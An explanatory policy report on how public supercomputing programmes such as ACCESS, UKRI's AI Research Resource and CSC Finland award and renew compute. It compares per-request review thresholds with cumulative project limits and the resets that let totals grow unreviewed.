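# Tracking a research project's total compute across renewals, supplements and extensions

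## How research computing is awarded, renewed and topped up

Many research projects need more computing power than their own institution owns. Governments pay for large shared supercomputers and run programmes that award time on them, usually free of charge. Each award, called an allocation, is an amount of computing time that one project may use within a fixed period. Programmes generally review large requests more closely than small ones, so a project that makes enough small requests can use as much time as a large project without being reviewed as one. A possible remedy is to track the project's total use since it began and review it more closely when the total passes a set amount. Whether that is worth the effort depends first on how the programmes work.

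The common unit for work with artificial intelligence (AI) is the GPU-hour, which is one graphics processor used or reserved for one hour. Some programmes instead count node-hours, where a node is one of the many computers that make up a supercomputer. Others award their own credits, which researchers exchange for time on a particular machine.

### Applications and size classes

A lead researcher (in the United States, the principal investigator) applies for the whole team, describes the planned work and estimates the time it will take. The request's size class determines how much the researcher must write and who reads it. ACCESS, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) programme that allocates time on academic machines across the country, applies the same criteria to every request but examines larger requests more closely. According to ACCESS's *Project Types*, a request for up to 400,000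 credits needs only a short overview, and the programme confirms that the applicant is eligible and the machine suitable. An applicant for more than 3 million credits writes up to ten pages for a panel that considers requests every six months.

Other programmes also review larger requests more heavily. The UK's AI Research Resource is a group of public supercomputers for AI work. Its smallest route offers 10,000 GPU-hours after a light-touch review by one member of staff, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* from UKRI, the country's main public research funder. Applicants for the much larger awards in the *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, reviewed one another's proposals. The NAIRR Pilot, a US trial of a national AI research resource, assigns two or more reviewers depending on the size and complexity of the request. International panels and technical staff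 spend four months on proposals for INCITE, which awards time on the US Department of Energy's largest machines (Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, 2026).

The American arrangements are changing. The NSF award that funds ACCESS ends in 2027, and a new operations centre is working out how a permanent national AI resource will run (Allen and Taufer, 2026, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*). NSF expects that centre to take over suitable functions from the pilot.

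### One project from first award to upgrade

In this invented example, a project trains a model to forecast river floods from satellite images. Its computing programme has a small class and a medium class. A staff member checks small-class awards, which are 10,000 GPU-hours, and two outside reviewers assess medium-class awards, which are up to 40,000. The project starts with a small-class award for 12 months.

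By month 8 the team has used 9,200 of its GPU-hours and asks for a supplement, which is more computing time within the current award period (UKRI calls this a top-up). The programme adds 5,000 GPU-hours without changing the end date or size class. A supplement usually takes less paperwork than a first application. ACCESS's *How-To*, for example, asks for a reason and a progress report.

In month 11 a team member leaves and the work slows. The lead researcher requests a three-month extension. An extension gives the project more time to use the computing it already has, but no additional computing. The guidance for Jetstream2, a US research cloud, states, "Extensions only add time."

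When the extended period ends in month 15, the team has used 14,000 of its 15,000 GPU-hours, and the remaining 1,000 lapse. The project then obtains a renewal, a new award that continues it after the current period, with 10,000 GPU-hours and another 12 months. The programme records this as a new period, even if the work, people and code stay the same.

Six months later the team has used up the renewed award. It can get no more GPU-hours in the small class, so it applies for an upgrade, which moves a running project into a larger size class. This is the first step that involves outside reviewers. They approve the full 40,000 GPU-hours of the medium class, and the programme subtracts the 10,000 the team has used since the renewal, leaving 30,000. (ACCESS makes a similar deduction when a project moves up a class.) The team uses 28,000 of these before the period ends in month 27.

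| Step | Month | GPU-hours allocated for the period | Period ends | Size class | Running total at this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First award | 0 | 10,000 | Month 12 | Small | 0 |
| Supplement | 8 | 15,000 | Month 12 | Small | 9,200 |
| Extension | 11 | 15,000 | Month 15 | Small | 12,000 |
| Renewal | 15 | 10,000 (new period) | Month 27 | Small | 14,000 |
| Upgrade | 21 | 40,000 | Month 27 | Medium | 24,000 |
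| End of period | 27 | – | – | Medium | 52,000 |

The last column is a running total of the compute the project has used across all its awards. No official in this example needed that total to do their job. The staff member who approved the renewal looked at a request for 10,000 GPU-hours, and the two outside reviewers looked at one for 40,000.

### Requested, awarded and consumed

The running total counts consumption, which can be a long way from what the researcher asked for or what the programme granted.

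Researchers receive less computing time than they request mainly because demand exceeds supply. In Canada's 2025 competition, researchers requested 43,862 "reference GPU unit-years" (a measure that puts different GPU models on one scale) and received 13,673, or 31%, according to the Alliance de recherche numérique du Canada's *Résultats du concours pour l'allocation de ressources pour 2025* (2025). For 2026, INCITE received 143 proposals requesting more than 141 million node-hours and made awards to 75 projects.

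Part of the gap comes from inflated requests. The Alliance de recherche numérique du Canada observes that researchers find their GPU needs hard to estimate and mostly ask for far more than necessary. Some of the inflation is deliberate. A scientist quoted in *Considering Time in Designing Large-Scale Systems for Scientific Computing* (2015) had asked for 62 million hours, received 50 million, and concluded that the team should have asked for 75 million to get the 62 million it needed. Applicants therefore have reasons to inflate the request sizes used in review rules, although they also have a reason to limit them where larger requests bring heavier review.

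Projects then use more or less time than they were awarded, because plans change, staff leave, and code runs slower or faster than expected. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (2018) examined US national machines, counting each pairing of a project with a machine as one allocation. It found that more than 60% of allocations outside the social, behavioural and economic sciences went completely unused, although these were small on average. Within those sciences, usage was 248% of the amount allocated, largely because one project overran its account by more than 2,000%. Awards can also change mid-period. Another scientist in *Considering Time* requested 15 million hours, was granted 12 million and finished with 15 million, at a facility where staff took unused time from slow projects every quarter and gave it to busy ones.

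Researchers can even use a lot of compute without an award. Canadian researchers with an active account may run jobs on idle capacity, and the Alliance de recherche numérique du Canada reports that several groups with no competition award have used enough this way to meet or exceed the minimum size for entering the competition.

A project's compute consumption can mean the time it used or the time it was charged for. ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputing service, reports the two separately in *Monthly Reporting* (2026) because it does not charge for jobs in its low-priority queue. Accounting systems almost universally charge for the capacity a job reserves, whether or not the job keeps it busy, according to *FAIR-Compute* (2026), a British study of shared research infrastructure. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025) found that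 on Polaris, a US supercomputer where each job has sole use of its assigned GPUs, about 75% of jobs kept those GPUs working for half of the runtime or less. A running total in GPU-hours will therefore usually be a total of reserved hours, and so an upper estimate of the computing that took place.

### Merit review and security vetting

Closer review can mean merit review or security vetting. In merit review, experts judge whether the research is valuable and whether the team will use the machine efficiently. Security vetting is a check on who the users are and whether the work could cause harm. Neither can replace the other, because people who should not have access can submit an excellent proposal, and most weak proposals are harmless.

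The programmes designed their size classes mainly for merit, fairness and efficient use. ACCESS aims to keep the process easy for the many researchers with small needs, and it strictly enforces each class's limit "to maintain fairness across the community". Its reviewers consider a project's methods, research plan, efficient use of the machine and fit with any supporting grant. In Canada, the minimum request size is partly a way to limit the workload of the more than 100 volunteer experts who do the scientific review. The Alliance de recherche numérique du Canada raised that minimum in 2024, mainly to reduce the number of applications.

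Security checks apply to all projects, whatever their size. Since a change of NSF policy in 2025, every ACCESS user must belong to a known organisation, use an email address that matches it, and have no association with the entities on several US government restriction lists. These checks recur when a project makes a new request, including for a supplement or an extension, and a single user with a mismatched address blocks the request. In the UK, UKRI sets expectations for due diligence on collaborators even for its 10,000 GPU-hour awards. The *AI open access call*, with awards up to 140 times as large, collected similar information in a part of the form that assessors did not score, and its guidance sets no award size above which further vetting begins.

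No public programme appears to tie security vetting to the amount of compute. The closest example is in the UK, where assessors for the open access call, and for an earlier UKRI route that began at 50,000 GPU-hours, scored how applicants would handle ethics and responsible research. The criteria for the small route contain no such item. Reviews of larger projects therefore consider possible harm, but only as one criterion in a merit competition, and this involves no check on the users.

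Vetting users by how much compute they use is a proposal from the debate about commercial AI. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) would have cloud companies identify their largest customers, much as banks must, and monitor accumulated chip-hours when no one can predict how much a customer will need. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would make such checks a legal duty above a set amount of compute. The discussion about public machines is at an earlier stage. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an unanswered question how anyone could be sure that researchers use the compute they receive for its stated purpose.

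Compute is used as a sign of risk because more capable AI models have generally taken more compute to train, and because it is convenient. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that overseers can measure compute and estimate it before a model exists, but that it predicts risk poorly and may serve best as a first filter. Hazardous work can need very little compute. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a new purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

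### The two rules

Whichever kind of review a programme has in mind, it needs a rule for when to start. Let T be the scrutiny threshold, the amount of compute at which closer review begins, and let r be the size of a single request. Request-based review starts when

r ≥ T.

Now let c1 be the compute that the project consumes under its first award, c2 under its second, and so on up to the current award, number n. A cumulative trigger starts a review when

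c1 + c2 + … + cn ≥ T.

The left-hand side of the second rule is the running total. Suppose that T is 50,000 GPU-hours and that a project receives six awards of 10,000 GPU-hours, one after the other, and uses up each of them. Under the first rule, the programme compares each award with T separately, so review never starts. Under the second, the running total reaches 50,000 when the project uses the last hour of its fifth award, triggering review before the sixth award.

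The result depends on whether the programme adds up awards or consumption. If the same project used only 8,000 GPU-hours of each award, its running total would stop at 48,000 and would not trigger a review, although the programme had awarded 60,000. A programme that added up awards would start its review when it approved the fifth award, before the project had used any of that award's time.

The two rules also differ in timing. Request-based review happens while an application is pending, before the project uses the computing it has requested. A consumption-based trigger can fire on any day of the award period, when no application is pending and the project has already used T GPU-hours.

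## The case for judging each request by its own size

Request-based review happens before a project uses the compute, so reviewers can still refuse the request, reduce it or suggest a more suitable machine. It is also fast for the many researchers who need little, and it lets the programme reassess a project whenever the team wants more.

### Quick decisions on small requests

Small requests move quickly because few people handle them. EuroHPC JU, which buys and runs supercomputers for the European Union and its partner countries, lets start-ups and other small companies try out a machine. According to its *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), staff check that the applicant is eligible and the work technically suitable, take applications in order of arrival, and can give access within two working days. ACCESS typically decides on requests in its three smaller classes within two weeks.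 The NAIRR Pilot now also has a Start-Up award. Michael and Middelkoop's *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (2025) describes it as a capped amount of time on one machine for up to three months. Applicants submit an online form and an optional one-page document, and hear within two weeks.

Fast approval matters most at the start of a project, when the team does not yet know how its code will run. Michael and Middelkoop advise applicants to test their work with samples of different sizes on the same or a similar machine, and to calculate the full request from the results. A team that had to wait for a panel before running its first test would have to guess, and Canada's experience suggests that researchers guess high. Small, lightly reviewed awards let teams test first, which improves their later, larger requests.

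Judging each request by its own size also leaves expert reviewers free for the large ones. On the UK's Innovator route, which offered awards of 50,000 GPU-hours or more, applicants reviewed an average of five proposals each, and anyone who missed the review deadline lost their own application. The same effort would be hard to justify for a 10,000 GPU-hour award, which is a little more than one GPU running for a year. ACCESS reserves its most rigorous process, comparable to the review of an NSF grant proposal, for its largest class, on the grounds that those requests together represent a significant public investment.

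The NAIRR Pilot's full awards, which have at least two reviewers for each proposal, suggest how long decisions can take without a light route. The call text in ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, on a US national laboratory's website, offered decisions by the end of the month on proposals that arrived by the 15th. By September 2025 the stated time was up to three months, and *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) gave the same figure the following January. Reviewer workload may not be the only cause, since the programme also has to match each successful project to a machine. Even so, a small project with an urgent need would do better with the two-week route.

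### A purpose that reviewers can judge

A request describes work that the team is about to do, so a reviewer can compare the amount requested with that work. In an example that Michael and Middelkoop rate as excellent, the team lists four tasks, estimates the number of training runs for each, and cites its own earlier measurement of about 500 GPU-hours per run, so a reviewer can check the sums line by line. In a weaker example they give, the applicants ask for 18,000 node-hours on a machine with four GPUs per node, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The earlier experiments the applicants cite add up to less than 6,000 GPU-hours, and they never explain how they got from one figure to the other.

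The applicants' past consumption would not have helped with either decision. The weaker request fails because of its own arithmetic, whether the team has previously used no compute or a million GPU-hours. Likewise, a long history does not make a small, well-argued request less reasonable. A team that retrains a forecasting model every year with 10,000 GPU-hours would reach a threshold of 50,000 GPU-hours at the end of its fifth year, even though it had used only about one GPU on average. If the purpose of closer review is to ration a scarce machine, there seems to be little reason for that team to face a panel in year six when it did not in year one.

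This argument works well for merit review and less well for security vetting. If a team trains a single model across six awards, the reviewer of the sixth sees a request for a modest amount of compute to finish the training. The possible harm depends on the finished model, but nobody is required to add up the compute used to train it.

### A fresh check on the people

Each new request also lets the programme check who is on the project. Under ACCESS's 2025 eligibility rule, for example, one user whose email address and institution do not match blocks the whole team's request. When ACCESS (2025) announced the change on 24 September, it stopped processing new requests from teams that did not meet the rule, but it did not cancel the allocations of projects already under way. New requests include exchanges of credits for machine time, according to a letter to lead researchers in ACCESS's policies.

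Suppose a team of eight includes a former student who has moved to another university, and whose account lists the new email address but the old institution. The team can keep using the computing time it already has, but if the lead researcher wants a supplement, somebody must first correct or remove the student's account.

A project that grows in small steps goes through this check more often than one that receives everything at once. The flood-forecasting project described earlier made four further requests after its first application, and under ACCESS's rule each would have prompted a new review of the list of users. A single large award at the start would have prompted only one review.

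The check covers people's affiliations but not what they are doing with the compute. It also depends on the team making a request. ACCESS can award credits for the whole length of a research grant, so a team that exchanges all its credits early may not make another request for a long time.

A programme can also check accounts without waiting for a request. ACCESS has been closing the accounts of users with barred affiliations, which it listed in an October announcement (ACCESS, 2025). TACC, the supercomputing centre at the University of Texas at Austin, applied the email rule to every account from 6 January 2026 and said it would deactivate those with addresses from generic providers such as Gmail. Regular checks of all accounts would therefore provide much of the same protection under any rule for reviewing compute. The advantage of checking at each request is that the team has a strong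 reason to fix the problem quickly.

### The UK's Gateway and Innovator routes

The UK's AI Research Resource has applied the principle of light review for small requests and heavy review for large ones quite strictly. Through the resource's small route, Gateway, UKRI gives a project 10,000 GPU-hours on one of two supercomputers, Isambard-AI or Zenith, to use within three months. One staff member reviews the application, considering whether the project uses AI in a new way, has clear and useful outputs, and supports government priorities. Awards go out every two weeks, and successful applicants can expect to start computing about a month after they apply.

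A Gateway project can have one supplement, equal to 50% of the original award, if it has used more than 90% of its compute time and has enough of the three months left to use the rest. UKRI considers extensions only in exceptional circumstances. It does not limit how many applications a researcher can submit, but each must be "standalone", which the call does not define. When compute time is short, applicants who have not used the AI Research Resource before have priority.

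The Innovator route, described in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, offered larger projects 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months, and a researcher could lead only one application. Reviewers considered whether the amount of compute was appropriate and justified, which is not a criterion for Gateway awards. UKRI also expected applicants to have already used a smaller award. For those who had not, it treated the first month as a trial and withheld the full award until the project had proved feasible at scale, for example by using at least 10,000 GPU-hours.

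In its November 2025 guidance, UKRI planned to use two reviewers from the AI and high-performance computing community, but by December it had switched to review by fellow applicants. The *AI open access call* took over the Innovator's subject area in 2026, with the same minimum of 50,000 GPU-hours and a much higher maximum of 1.4 million. That call has since closed too, so the 50,000 GPU-hour minimum reflects UKRI's recent practice and may change in the next call.

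Dividing a large project into Gateway awards would not necessarily reduce the number of reviews. Each Innovator applicant led one application and reviewed about five, so each application received about five reviews, or one for every 10,000 to 30,000 GPU-hours. A Gateway award gets one review for 10,000 GPU-hours, or 15,000 with the supplement. However, no Gateway reviewer considers the whole project or has to decide whether the total is justified.

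### CSC Finland's three packages

CSC, Finland's national computing centre for research, has gone further and automated the smallest decisions. It awards credits called "billing units", and according to CSC's *Questions and answers related to the Billing Unit renewal (2025)*, it now keeps separate units for GPUs, ordinary processors, cloud services and storage. CSC's *Applying for Billing Units* lists a small GPU package of 10,000 units, medium packages of less than 100,000 and large ones of less than a million.

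According to CSC's *Resource allocation*, who reviews a request depends on its size. The system grants small packages immediately, and the units reach the project within an hour or two. A resource officer reviews medium requests in one to four weekdays. Large requests go to a board of CSC staff, which meets every two weeks and can consult other experts. The application system blocks further requests for 7 days after a project receives a small package and for 21 days after it receives a medium or large one.

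CSC also takes back time that projects leave unused. Six months after a project's last substantial award, CSC checks whether the project has used at least 40% of the time it had available. If not, CSC cuts the balance to 60% of that total. In CSC's worked example, a project has 25,000 GPU units left in March and receives another 135,000, making 160,000. If it has used less than 64,000 by September, its balance is cut to 96,000. A new award can postpone the next cut only if it is larger than half of the project's remaining balance.

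The cuts discourage projects from hoarding and encourage smaller, more frequent requests. Some of CSC's advice has the same effect. CSC recommends requesting no more than a year's use at a time, and it generally gives new projects a small amount at first and invites them to return once they have shown they can use it. When users' virtual desktops stop because the units have run out, CSC suggests taking a small package to resume work at once and reviewing consumption after two weeks. Repeated small requests are therefore a normal and approved way to run a project in Finland.

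### Repeat awards at NCAR, EuroHPC and NAIRR

Repeat awards are harder to assess elsewhere because some programmes publish few rules about them. UCAR, the university consortium that manages the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), allows 2,500 GPU-hours in a small award on its Derecho supercomputer and an equal supplement. It handles small requests continuously and sends large ones to a panel that meets twice a year. A project can therefore receive 5,000 GPU-hours without going to the panel. It must already have an NSF award, though, so experts have judged the underlying science at least once. Projects without outside funding are limited to 1,500 GPU-hours, plus an equal supplement.

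The EU's limit is much higher. Under EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, start-ups and small companies with supercomputing experience can receive up to 50,000 GPU-hours for at most three months, with approval within four working days. The same number of GPU-hours required five peer reviews on the UK's Innovator route. The machines differ, so the amounts of computing are not identical, but the contrast suggests that scrutiny thresholds depend a good deal on each programme's aims and spare capacity. Neither the Fast Lane nor the Playground call includes a rule on whether a company can receive consecutive awards.

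NAIRR projects must finish within 12 months. According to *Allocations*, a guide from the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, a team can request an extension through the pilot's ticketing system, and the answer depends on the project's scope and the time available on the machine. Michael and Middelkoop write that the process for getting a supplement is similar to a first application. They also mention "expansion" awards with an accelerated review, but give no size limit for them.

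Neither their slides nor those of Dahan and colleagues describe a renewal. CUIT's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a guide for researchers at Columbia University, directs projects that need more than a year to other programmes. But a researcher can have several NAIRR proposals and active projects at once, and can run a NAIRR project alongside an ACCESS project. An applicant could therefore continue a line of work by proposing the next stage as a new project.

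Teams have little reason to split a project into smaller requests just to avoid scrutiny. A 2024 version of NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* set no upper limit on how much a team could request, and even a small full proposal gets two reviewers. The programme does not publish the amounts at which it adds more reviewers. Only the Start-Up award, with its short form and quick decision, has a clearly lighter review.

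### What the ceilings add up to

In the UK, a Gateway award with its supplement provides 15,000 GPU-hours and lasts three months. Under the published limits, a project that took four in a row could receive 60,000 GPU-hours in a year, more than the 50,000 at which the Innovator route began.

In Finland, a project that took a small GPU package every week would receive about 520,000 units in a year. A single request for 100,000 units would go to the board, but the weekly packages would reach that total in the tenth week without needing staff approval.

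CSC's medium packages add up to even more, though an officer at least reads every request. With a 21-day wait and a few days for the officer's decision, a project could get about 15 a year. At just under 100,000 units each, they would total about 1.5 million, more than the board can grant in a single large package.

| Route | Largest award, including any supplement | Awards in a year | Total for the year | Amount for comparison |
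|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKRI Gateway | 15,000 GPU-hours | 4 | 60,000 GPU-hours | 50,000 GPU-hours (peer review) |
| CSC small GPU package | 10,000 units | 52 | 520,000 units | 100,000 units (board review) |
| CSC medium GPU package | Just under 100,000 units | About 15 | About 1.5 million units | 100,000 units (board review) |
| EuroHPC JU Fast Lane | 50,000 GPU-hours | 4 | 200,000 GPU-hours | 50,000 GPU-hours (limit for one award) |

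CSC's units are not GPU-hours, so the Finnish totals are comparable only with CSC's own threshold. The Fast Lane total assumes that EuroHPC JU would approve four consecutive awards to the same company. All the figures are the maximum that the rules on size and waiting time would permit if there were no other constraints. They don't measure whether applicants actually divide their projects this way.

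### What keeps real totals lower

The UK total shrinks once the calculation accounts for time. The Innovator's 50,000 GPU-hours were for six months, and in six months two Gateway awards with supplements provide only 30,000. The figure of four awards a year also assumes no gaps between them. If a team applied for each award only after finishing the last, the month's wait for access would lengthen the cycle to four months. The team would then get three awards a year, totalling 45,000 GPU-hours, which is below the Innovator minimum.

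UKRI's method of choosing projects makes a long run of awards unlikely when demand is high. The delivery team sorts applications into three tiers and, if there is too little computing time for everyone, uses partial randomisation to decide among those in the top two. If, for illustration, each application had an even chance of success, a team would have a one in 16 chance of winning four in a row. Returning applicants should do worse, because newcomers have priority. UKRI also does not carry unsuccessful applications forward, so those applicants have to apply again.

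Under the newcomer rule, UKRI already takes some account of history on a route where it otherwise judges each application separately. UKRI considers whether an applicant has used the service before, but not how much. The rule's protection is also weakest when demand for the machines is low, because returning applicants lose nothing if there is enough time for everyone.

The standalone rule could be a stronger barrier. Read strictly, it would prevent a researcher from obtaining four awards for four stages of the same training run, because the later stages would depend on the earlier ones. A looser reading would let each stage qualify if it had its own aim and output. The outcome depends largely on whether whoever reads the fourth application knows about the other three, and the published assessment criteria do not include a comparison with earlier awards.

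A large project also has good reasons to apply for a large award. The top Innovator award was as large as ten Gateway awards with supplements, and a team had to win it only once. Splitting the work would mainly help a team that expected to fail peer review or could not wait for the next call. In the *AI open access call*, earlier GPU use counted in an applicant's favour, because assessors looked for evidence that the research could not progress without more compute. ACCESS's *Prepare Requests* likewise encourages researchers to start small and upgrade, although ACCESS also caps the credits for any one grant.

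The Finnish total is harder to dismiss, because CSC states that a project's previous use and remaining balance affect what it receives. An officer or the board can act on that when considering a medium or large request. The system grants small packages immediately, so no reviewer weighs the project's history. Academic teams still have to describe their research and results in the form, and CSC may reject incomplete or incorrect applications, or those where it suspects a breach of its terms of use.

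The cuts to unused time do not stop the weekly packages either. A project that uses its units as they arrive has none left to cut, and each new package of 10,000 units postpones the next cut as long as the project's balance stays below 20,000.

CSC's published rules do not cap the number of small packages a project can receive. The only fixed limit is the seven-day wait, which allows a project to receive more than five times the board's threshold in a year. CSC monitors consumption and may ask "very large or resource-intensive projects" for progress updates, which it uses to plan capacity. It does not specify the amount at which a project counts as very large.

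## The case for a limit on the project's running total

A programme can stop small awards from adding up to a large project unnoticed by counting every award and supplement towards a single limit for the project. A team that reaches the limit has to apply to a larger class, with closer review, even if it needs only a little more compute. ACCESS runs its projects this way, although it resets the count more often than the rule first suggests.

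### Fairness between applicants

ACCESS sets its limits for reasons of fairness, not security, and enforces them strictly because its requests are so easy to submit. Boerner, Deems and colleagues (2023), in *ACCESS*, describe the wider aim as giving researchers equitable access to the machines, whatever the size of their institution or the scale of their work.

If ACCESS judged each request alone, a team could avoid expert review by splitting its request. A team that asked for 2 million credits at once would have to write a three-page proposal, wait while experts read it, and persuade them that its methods were sound and its code efficient. Another team could get the same amount through five awards of 400,000 credits, with only a short overview for each. Other teams would soon learn to split their requests, and only newcomers would still go through expert review.

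Under XSEDE, the programme that ACCESS replaced in 2022, teams with modest needs could renew every year without going to the allocations committee, according to Jetstream2, and could add computing time beyond their original request. ACCESS kept the light review for small projects but set a limit that lasts for the life of the project.

### How the limit works

ACCESS has four size classes and awards the first three in credits. ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator* values one credit at about one core-hour (one processor core for one hour) or one gigabyte of storage. A GPU-hour takes more credits, at a rate that depends on the machine.

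| Class | Credit limit | Project description | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 | Short overview | Eligibility and suitability |
| Discover | 1,500,000 | One page | Eligibility and suitability |
| Accelerate | 3,000,000 | Three pages | Merit review by panel members |
| Maximize | None (awarded in each machine's own units) | Up to ten pages | Merit review at a panel meeting |

The largest change in scrutiny therefore comes at 1.5 million credits, where panel members begin to judge the research plan. (One page of Jetstream2's guidance puts everything under 3 million outside the committee, but ACCESS itself lists panel merit review for Accelerate.)

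These limits cover the whole project. A project with a merit-reviewed grant can last as long as the grant, so a Discover project on a three-year grant has 1.5 million credits for all three years together. A project without such a grant gets 12 months, and the lead researcher can extend it by 12 months at a time, up to five years in total, as long as its use stays within the limit. An Explore project that ran for the full five years would have an average of 80,000 credits a year.

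ACCESS gives a team up to half the limit at the start and requires a progress report before releasing the rest. The report is at most three pages long and covers the work so far, how the computing supported it, any publications on the way, and how the team will use the remaining credits to finish the work.

ACCESS calls the request for the second half a supplement, and a project can have only one. It only completes the amount that the project's class already allowed, whereas a supplement on the UK's Gateway route adds 50% to a full award. A Discover project can receive 750,000 credits, then another 750,000, and after that it has to move to a higher class.

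Extensions do not add credits either. A team with a grant can ask for an extension if the funder moves the grant's end date, and it can have one extension of up to six months after the grant ends to wrap up the work. The project forfeits any unused credits at the end of the period. The centre that runs a machine may also reduce a project's balance earlier, most commonly when a team with a lot of time left asks for an extension. A team cannot pass spare credits to another project, because ACCESS allows exchanges only within a project.

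Under these rules, outside reviewers would have assessed the flood-forecasting project described earlier much sooner. The small class's limit of 10,000 GPU-hours would have applied to the whole project, so the programme could not have added 5,000 in month 8. To go beyond 10,000, the team would have needed an upgrade then instead of in month 21.

A firm limit also avoids the timing problem of a trigger based on consumption. Under ACCESS's rule, a project that reaches its limit has no credits left, and the team must apply again before computing further. Reviewers therefore still decide in advance, but the project's earlier use counts. Staff don't have to watch for the total to pass the threshold, because the project stops when its credits run out.

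### The upgrade calculation

If a team needs more than its class allows, it applies for an upgrade. Its new proposal should describe what it achieved with the smaller allocation, so that reviewers know about the earlier work. Jetstream2 advises teams to exchange all their credits first, and to contact ACCESS when they have used about 90% of their machine time. The project keeps the same allocation number when it moves to the larger class.

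ACCESS subtracts earlier use from the new award. The project starts with "half of the total amount for the new opportunity minus the amount consumed" in the smaller class ("opportunity" is ACCESS's word for a size class). Let L be the limit of the new class and u the credits that the project has already used. The most natural reading is that the starting amount is

L/2 − u.

If an Explore project uses all 400,000 of its credits and then moves to Discover, where the limit is 1.5 million, it starts there with 350,000 credits. That is half the new limit, 750,000, minus the 400,000 already used. After a progress report, the project can receive the other 750,000, which brings its total to 1.5 million. A team that began in Discover would have received the same amount, so starting small doesn't change the total.

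The sentence can also mean half of what remains after the subtraction:

(L − u)/2.

The same project would then start with 550,000 credits. If its second release were the usual 750,000, its total would be 1.7 million, which is over the limit. To prevent that, ACCESS would have to reduce the second release to 550,000 as well. The table shows both readings for this project and for one that has used up the Discover class and moves to Accelerate.

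| Move | Reading | Starting amount | After progress report | Total, including earlier use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore to Discover, 400,000 used | L/2 − u | 350,000 | 750,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Explore to Discover, 400,000 used | (L − u)/2 | 550,000 | 550,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Discover to Accelerate, 1,500,000 used | L/2 − u | 0 | 1,500,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Discover to Accelerate, 1,500,000 used | (L − u)/2 | 750,000 | 750,000 | 3,000,000 |

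The first reading fits the supplement rule better, because the total is correct without adjusting the second release. But it has the odd result that the project that has used up Discover would start Accelerate with no credits, even though panel members had approved the move. This may not matter much, since ACCESS lets a team attach its progress report to the upgrade request, and staff could presumably release the second half straight away. On either reading the project ends with 3 million credits, and the only difference is how much it can use before it has to report.

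The subtraction covers only the credits a project has used, which leaves a small gap. Suppose the Explore team follows Jetstream2's advice and asks for its upgrade after using 360,000 credits. On the first reading, it starts the upgrade with 390,000. If it also keeps its 40,000 unused credits, which ACCESS's published rule does not settle, its total could reach 1.54 million.

Teams can request the smaller classes at any time, but the Maximize panel meets only twice a year, so moving beyond Accelerate takes longer. According to ACCESS's published calendar, one request window closed on 31 July 2026 and the next opened on 15 December, for awards that start on 1 April 2027. A team that used the last of its 3 million credits in early August 2026 would have had to wait about eight months for a Maximize award. A firm limit can therefore stop good research for most of a year if the team plans badly,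 and the wait is likely to be longer when the review behind the limit is more rigorous.

### Where the count starts again

A reset sets the counted total back to zero. University clusters often have one every year. Southern Methodist University's *Project Reviews and Allocation Renewals* gives the example of a project that has used 40,000 of its 50,000 CPU-hours. When the university renews the allocation for another year, the recorded use goes back to 0 and the project has 50,000 CPU-hours available again.

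ACCESS resets the count when a project renews under a new grant. The project is then entitled to the full limit of its class and loses only its unused credits. According to ACCESS's instructions, the lead researcher also chooses the class again. So a project that has used 1.5 million credits under one grant can renew as a Discover project and receive up to 1.5 million more. If it had asked for the same amount under the old grant, it would have needed an upgrade to Accelerate and a merit review.

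Renewal is also the ordinary way to continue a project near its end date. Jetstream2 advises its users that renewals are always preferable to extensions at that point. Teams that follow this advice can therefore reset their totals without intending to avoid review.

The count also applies to each grant separately. In general, a lead researcher can have one project for every merit-reviewed grant. ACCESS caps the credits for any single grant at the Accelerate limit of 3 million over the grant's whole life, and a team that needs more must apply for Maximize. This prevents a researcher from splitting one grant across several projects to get more than 3 million credits. ACCESS also expects close collaborators with linked grants to submit a single joint request. But a researcher whose grants overlap may run a separate project for each. Deems (2026), the former head of ACCESS's allocations service,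 presents this to prospective users as one of the programme's basic rules in the slides *Leveraging National Supercomputing Resources for Research and Education*.

| Route | Credits available | Merit review by ACCESS's panel |
|---|---|---|
| One grant, Discover | 1,500,000 | None |
| One grant, upgraded from Discover to Accelerate | 3,000,000 | Once |
| Three successive grants, Discover each time | 4,500,000 | None |
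| Three overlapping grants, a Discover project for each | 4,500,000 | None |

A line of research with three grants can therefore receive 4.5 million credits without a panel review by ACCESS. That is one and a half times the amount at which a team with a single grant would have to write ten pages for the panel meeting. If the grants ran one after another for three years each, the team would average a modest 500,000 credits a year. If they ran at the same time, it could use all 4.5 million within three years. In both cases the team would have to submit three progress reports to get the full amount, but nobody has to read them together.

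The rules even give a researcher with several related grants a reason to set up a separate project for each. ACCESS allows similar work under different grants to share a single project. A shared project would need a merit review above 1.5 million credits and a full panel review above 3 million, while three separate Discover projects would need neither. But a single project is more convenient, since it has one set of reports and one balance, and the team can move its time freely between machines.

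These resets are hard to reconcile with the aim of fairness between researchers. Someone without a grant must put all their research into one project, which can last no more than five years, though they can have extra projects for teaching or for a web service that lets other people use the machines. Someone with three grants can have three full limits, and can renew each of them when the next grant arrives. Successful grant-holders probably do need more computing, because they have more staff and more work under way. But ACCESS gives equal treatment to grants rather than researchers, so researchers who win more grants get more computing before anyone on the panel looks at their plans.

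ACCESS sets no maximum for first awards or supplements in the Maximize class, so there is no fixed limit to reset, though the centres may set limits for their own machines. The awards are already large. In one round in 2024, 90 projects received nearly 1.6 billion CPU-hours and more than 4 million GPU-hours (ACCESS, 2024). The average project got about 18 million CPU-hours. At ACCESS's rough rate of one credit per core-hour, that is about six times the Accelerate limit, not counting GPU time.

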